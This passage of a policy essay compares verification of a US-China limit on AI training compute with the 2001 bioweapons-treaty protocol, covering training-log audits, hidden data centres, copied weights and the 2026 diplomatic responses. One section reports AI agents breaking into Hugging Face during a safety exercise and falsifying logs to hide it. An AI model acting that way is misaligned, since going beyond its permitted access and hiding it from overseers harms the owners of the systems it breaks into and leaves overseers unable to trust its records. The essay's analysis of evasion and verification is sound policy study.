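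| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

To let inspectors check a training log, the developer would save copies of the model at regular points, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick some stretches of training at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they got the next saved copy. If 50 of 1,000 stretches were false and the inspectors repeated 50, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. Repeating a calculation gives a clearer answer than a random visit to a laboratory, although small differences between machines can make the comparison difficult.

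A log can also be accurate but incomplete, so the plan needs power meters. If the chips ran at full power for 100 days and the log covers 50, the developer must explain the other 50 days. Baker and colleagues list the remaining problems, such as code and data designed to pass these checks while hiding a violation.

They also point out that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that can build a hidden one faces a 30 per cent risk of being caught, however good the other checks are. Mahley said much the same about declared laboratories.

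Several methods can expose the same hidden site. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 per cent. But a small, loyal staff would weaken all three at once, so the true figure would be lower.

### Company secrets and military data centres

Secrecy is at least as serious a problem for AI as it was for the drug industry. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn something from the layout of its equipment, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the product itself.

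The draft protocol let companies restrict what visitors saw. Under the newer proposals, a device vetted by both sides would analyse almost all the data on site and report only whether the developer had kept to the agreed limit. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between access and secrecy that the protocol's negotiators never resolved. But each government would have to trust equipment that the other had helped design, and Baker and colleagues describe severe security problems, including suppliers that one side distrusts.

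They suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors' findings already work in a similar way. Such a rule would be much stricter than the draft protocol.

Military data centres are harder to deal with. Exempting them from an agreement would give a cheat a legal hiding place, which was Mahley's complaint about exempt biodefence facilities, but covering them would put devices approved by a rival inside some of a country's most secret buildings. None of the technical proposals removes this choice, and of the objections raised in 2001, it applies to AI with the least change. A limit on large runs would also miss some military uses, because a model built for one narrow purpose may need little computing power.

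### Copied weights, model use and better algorithms

A trained model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. A thief could therefore run a powerful model in a building that no government would think to declare. If the developer has published the weights, inspectors cannot recover all the copies.

Baker and colleagues restrict their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that a model may be dangerous at a smaller scale. They think that network taps and records kept on the chips might show that a model had never left approved hardware. The other methods would be much weaker against a small operation. Few people need to know about it, so there may be no whistleblower, and its electricity use could fall within the power meters' margin of error. The inspector's task would then closely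 resemble the one in biology, which is to find a small group with a lawful-looking room and something that copies easily.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on computing. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 29,000 chips 100 days to train would take about 900 chips the same time five years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to have the same effect, and as they did so, the number of relevant sites would grow until Mahley's argument about lists applied again. Researchers can also develop many of these algorithms on small computers. R Street's claim that permitted and forbidden research look alike is right about this work, but wrong about a numerical limit on large training runs.

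A limit on computing would thus be easier to check than Article I of the BWC, but its wording would need updating, which Article I's never has. Nobody has found a reliable way to check compliance with Article I. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving compliance with a technical rule would not prove that the rule made anyone safer.

### The responses to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents used OpenAI's models, broke in during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

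Checks on large training runs would have done little about this, because the models already existed and running 700 agents probably took a small share of the computing used to train them. The protocol's visits would likewise have done little about an insider at USAMRIID. The falsified logs are a good reason to keep verification records where the AI systems they describe cannot alter them.

Companies and the American government responded first with measures of their own:

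- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.
- On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes.
- In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026)).
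- On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI technology, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December officials met six of the companies that had signed the accord and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors might gain experience that a later inspectorate could use, much as trial visits would have helped the protocol's negotiators. But the companies will hire the auditors, and the announced terms don't give other governments a right to see the findings.

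The United States and China began their diplomatic response before the break-in. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists talks on AI among the main results of the May summit, although at first only Beijing formally announced them. In late September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither text mentions verification.

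Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations allowed, but that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. Such measures had a poor record under the BWC. One advantage of the AI channel is that a country whose hospital or power station has been attacked may already know about it and can ask questions.

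Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This went beyond a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) mentions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

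This rule would be hard to check, even for a willing inspector. A record may show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer made the decision or just accepted the machine's advice. In this respect the understanding is more like the BWC's purpose test than a limit on computing power.

As of 4 December, none of these measures included verification between states. Bessent's agenda for the dialogue, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, was to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing, keep human judgement in control and report incidents. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

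Baker and colleagues suggest that a severe AI incident might lead rivals to cooperate deeply and quickly, and cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. The anthrax letters, posted a week after those attacks, are a reason to narrow that claim. Governments cooperated against terrorists that autumn, but the United States still refused inspections between states. The 2026 responses to the break-in look similar so far, with company controls and national task forces moving fastest, as one would expect from the policy-window theory. But only five months have passed, and the break-in did far less harm than the letters.

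### Export controls again

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal.

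China, Iran and others made a related demand in Geneva, asking for relief from export controls in return for accepting the protocol. Wasil and colleagues reasonably recommend sharing the benefits of AI to attract members, but such a promise can also give governments a reason to hold up everything else, as the BWC's Article X did.

AI verification might make this bargain easier. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. The inspections themselves would then give China something it wanted. The protocol's negotiators could not offer anything comparable, because an exporter could not have learned from visits to a vaccine plant where each fermenter ended up or what its owner meant to do with it.

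### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference is that the negotiators of 2001 had a finished draft, which the United States had to reject in public. No government has negotiated anything similar for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft articles under which only members could own the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence, but researchers wrote them without having to satisfy any government.

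Technical work on verifying AI agreements is nearer to the stage that VEREX reached in 1993. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes three approaches that the two countries might combine, and says that the methods are at different stages of development and need more research and testing. Its authors include Chinese and Western researchers, but VEREX differed in that governments had commissioned it and could act on its report. Nobody had yet presented a text to the two presidents, so the lack of verification in the responses of 2026 is weaker evidence of refusal than the American speech of July 2001.

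An AI agreement could also start with just the United States and China, whereas any state in the Ad Hoc Group could block consensus. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two would not need to trust each other as long as each was confident that the other faced the same limits. They would still have to deal with copied weights and with developers in other countries, but they could do so later, an option the BWC's members did not have.

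Public opinion may also be more favourable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But the chemical weapons treaty was also popular, and it still had difficulty winning Senate approval.

Negotiating an agreement on AI would be harder in one respect. The protocol would have added checks to a ban that the convention's members had accepted decades earlier and that required most of them to give up little. Governments have not agreed to limit AI training, so they would have to accept a limit and inspections at the same time, on a technology that both leading countries expect to make them richer and stronger.
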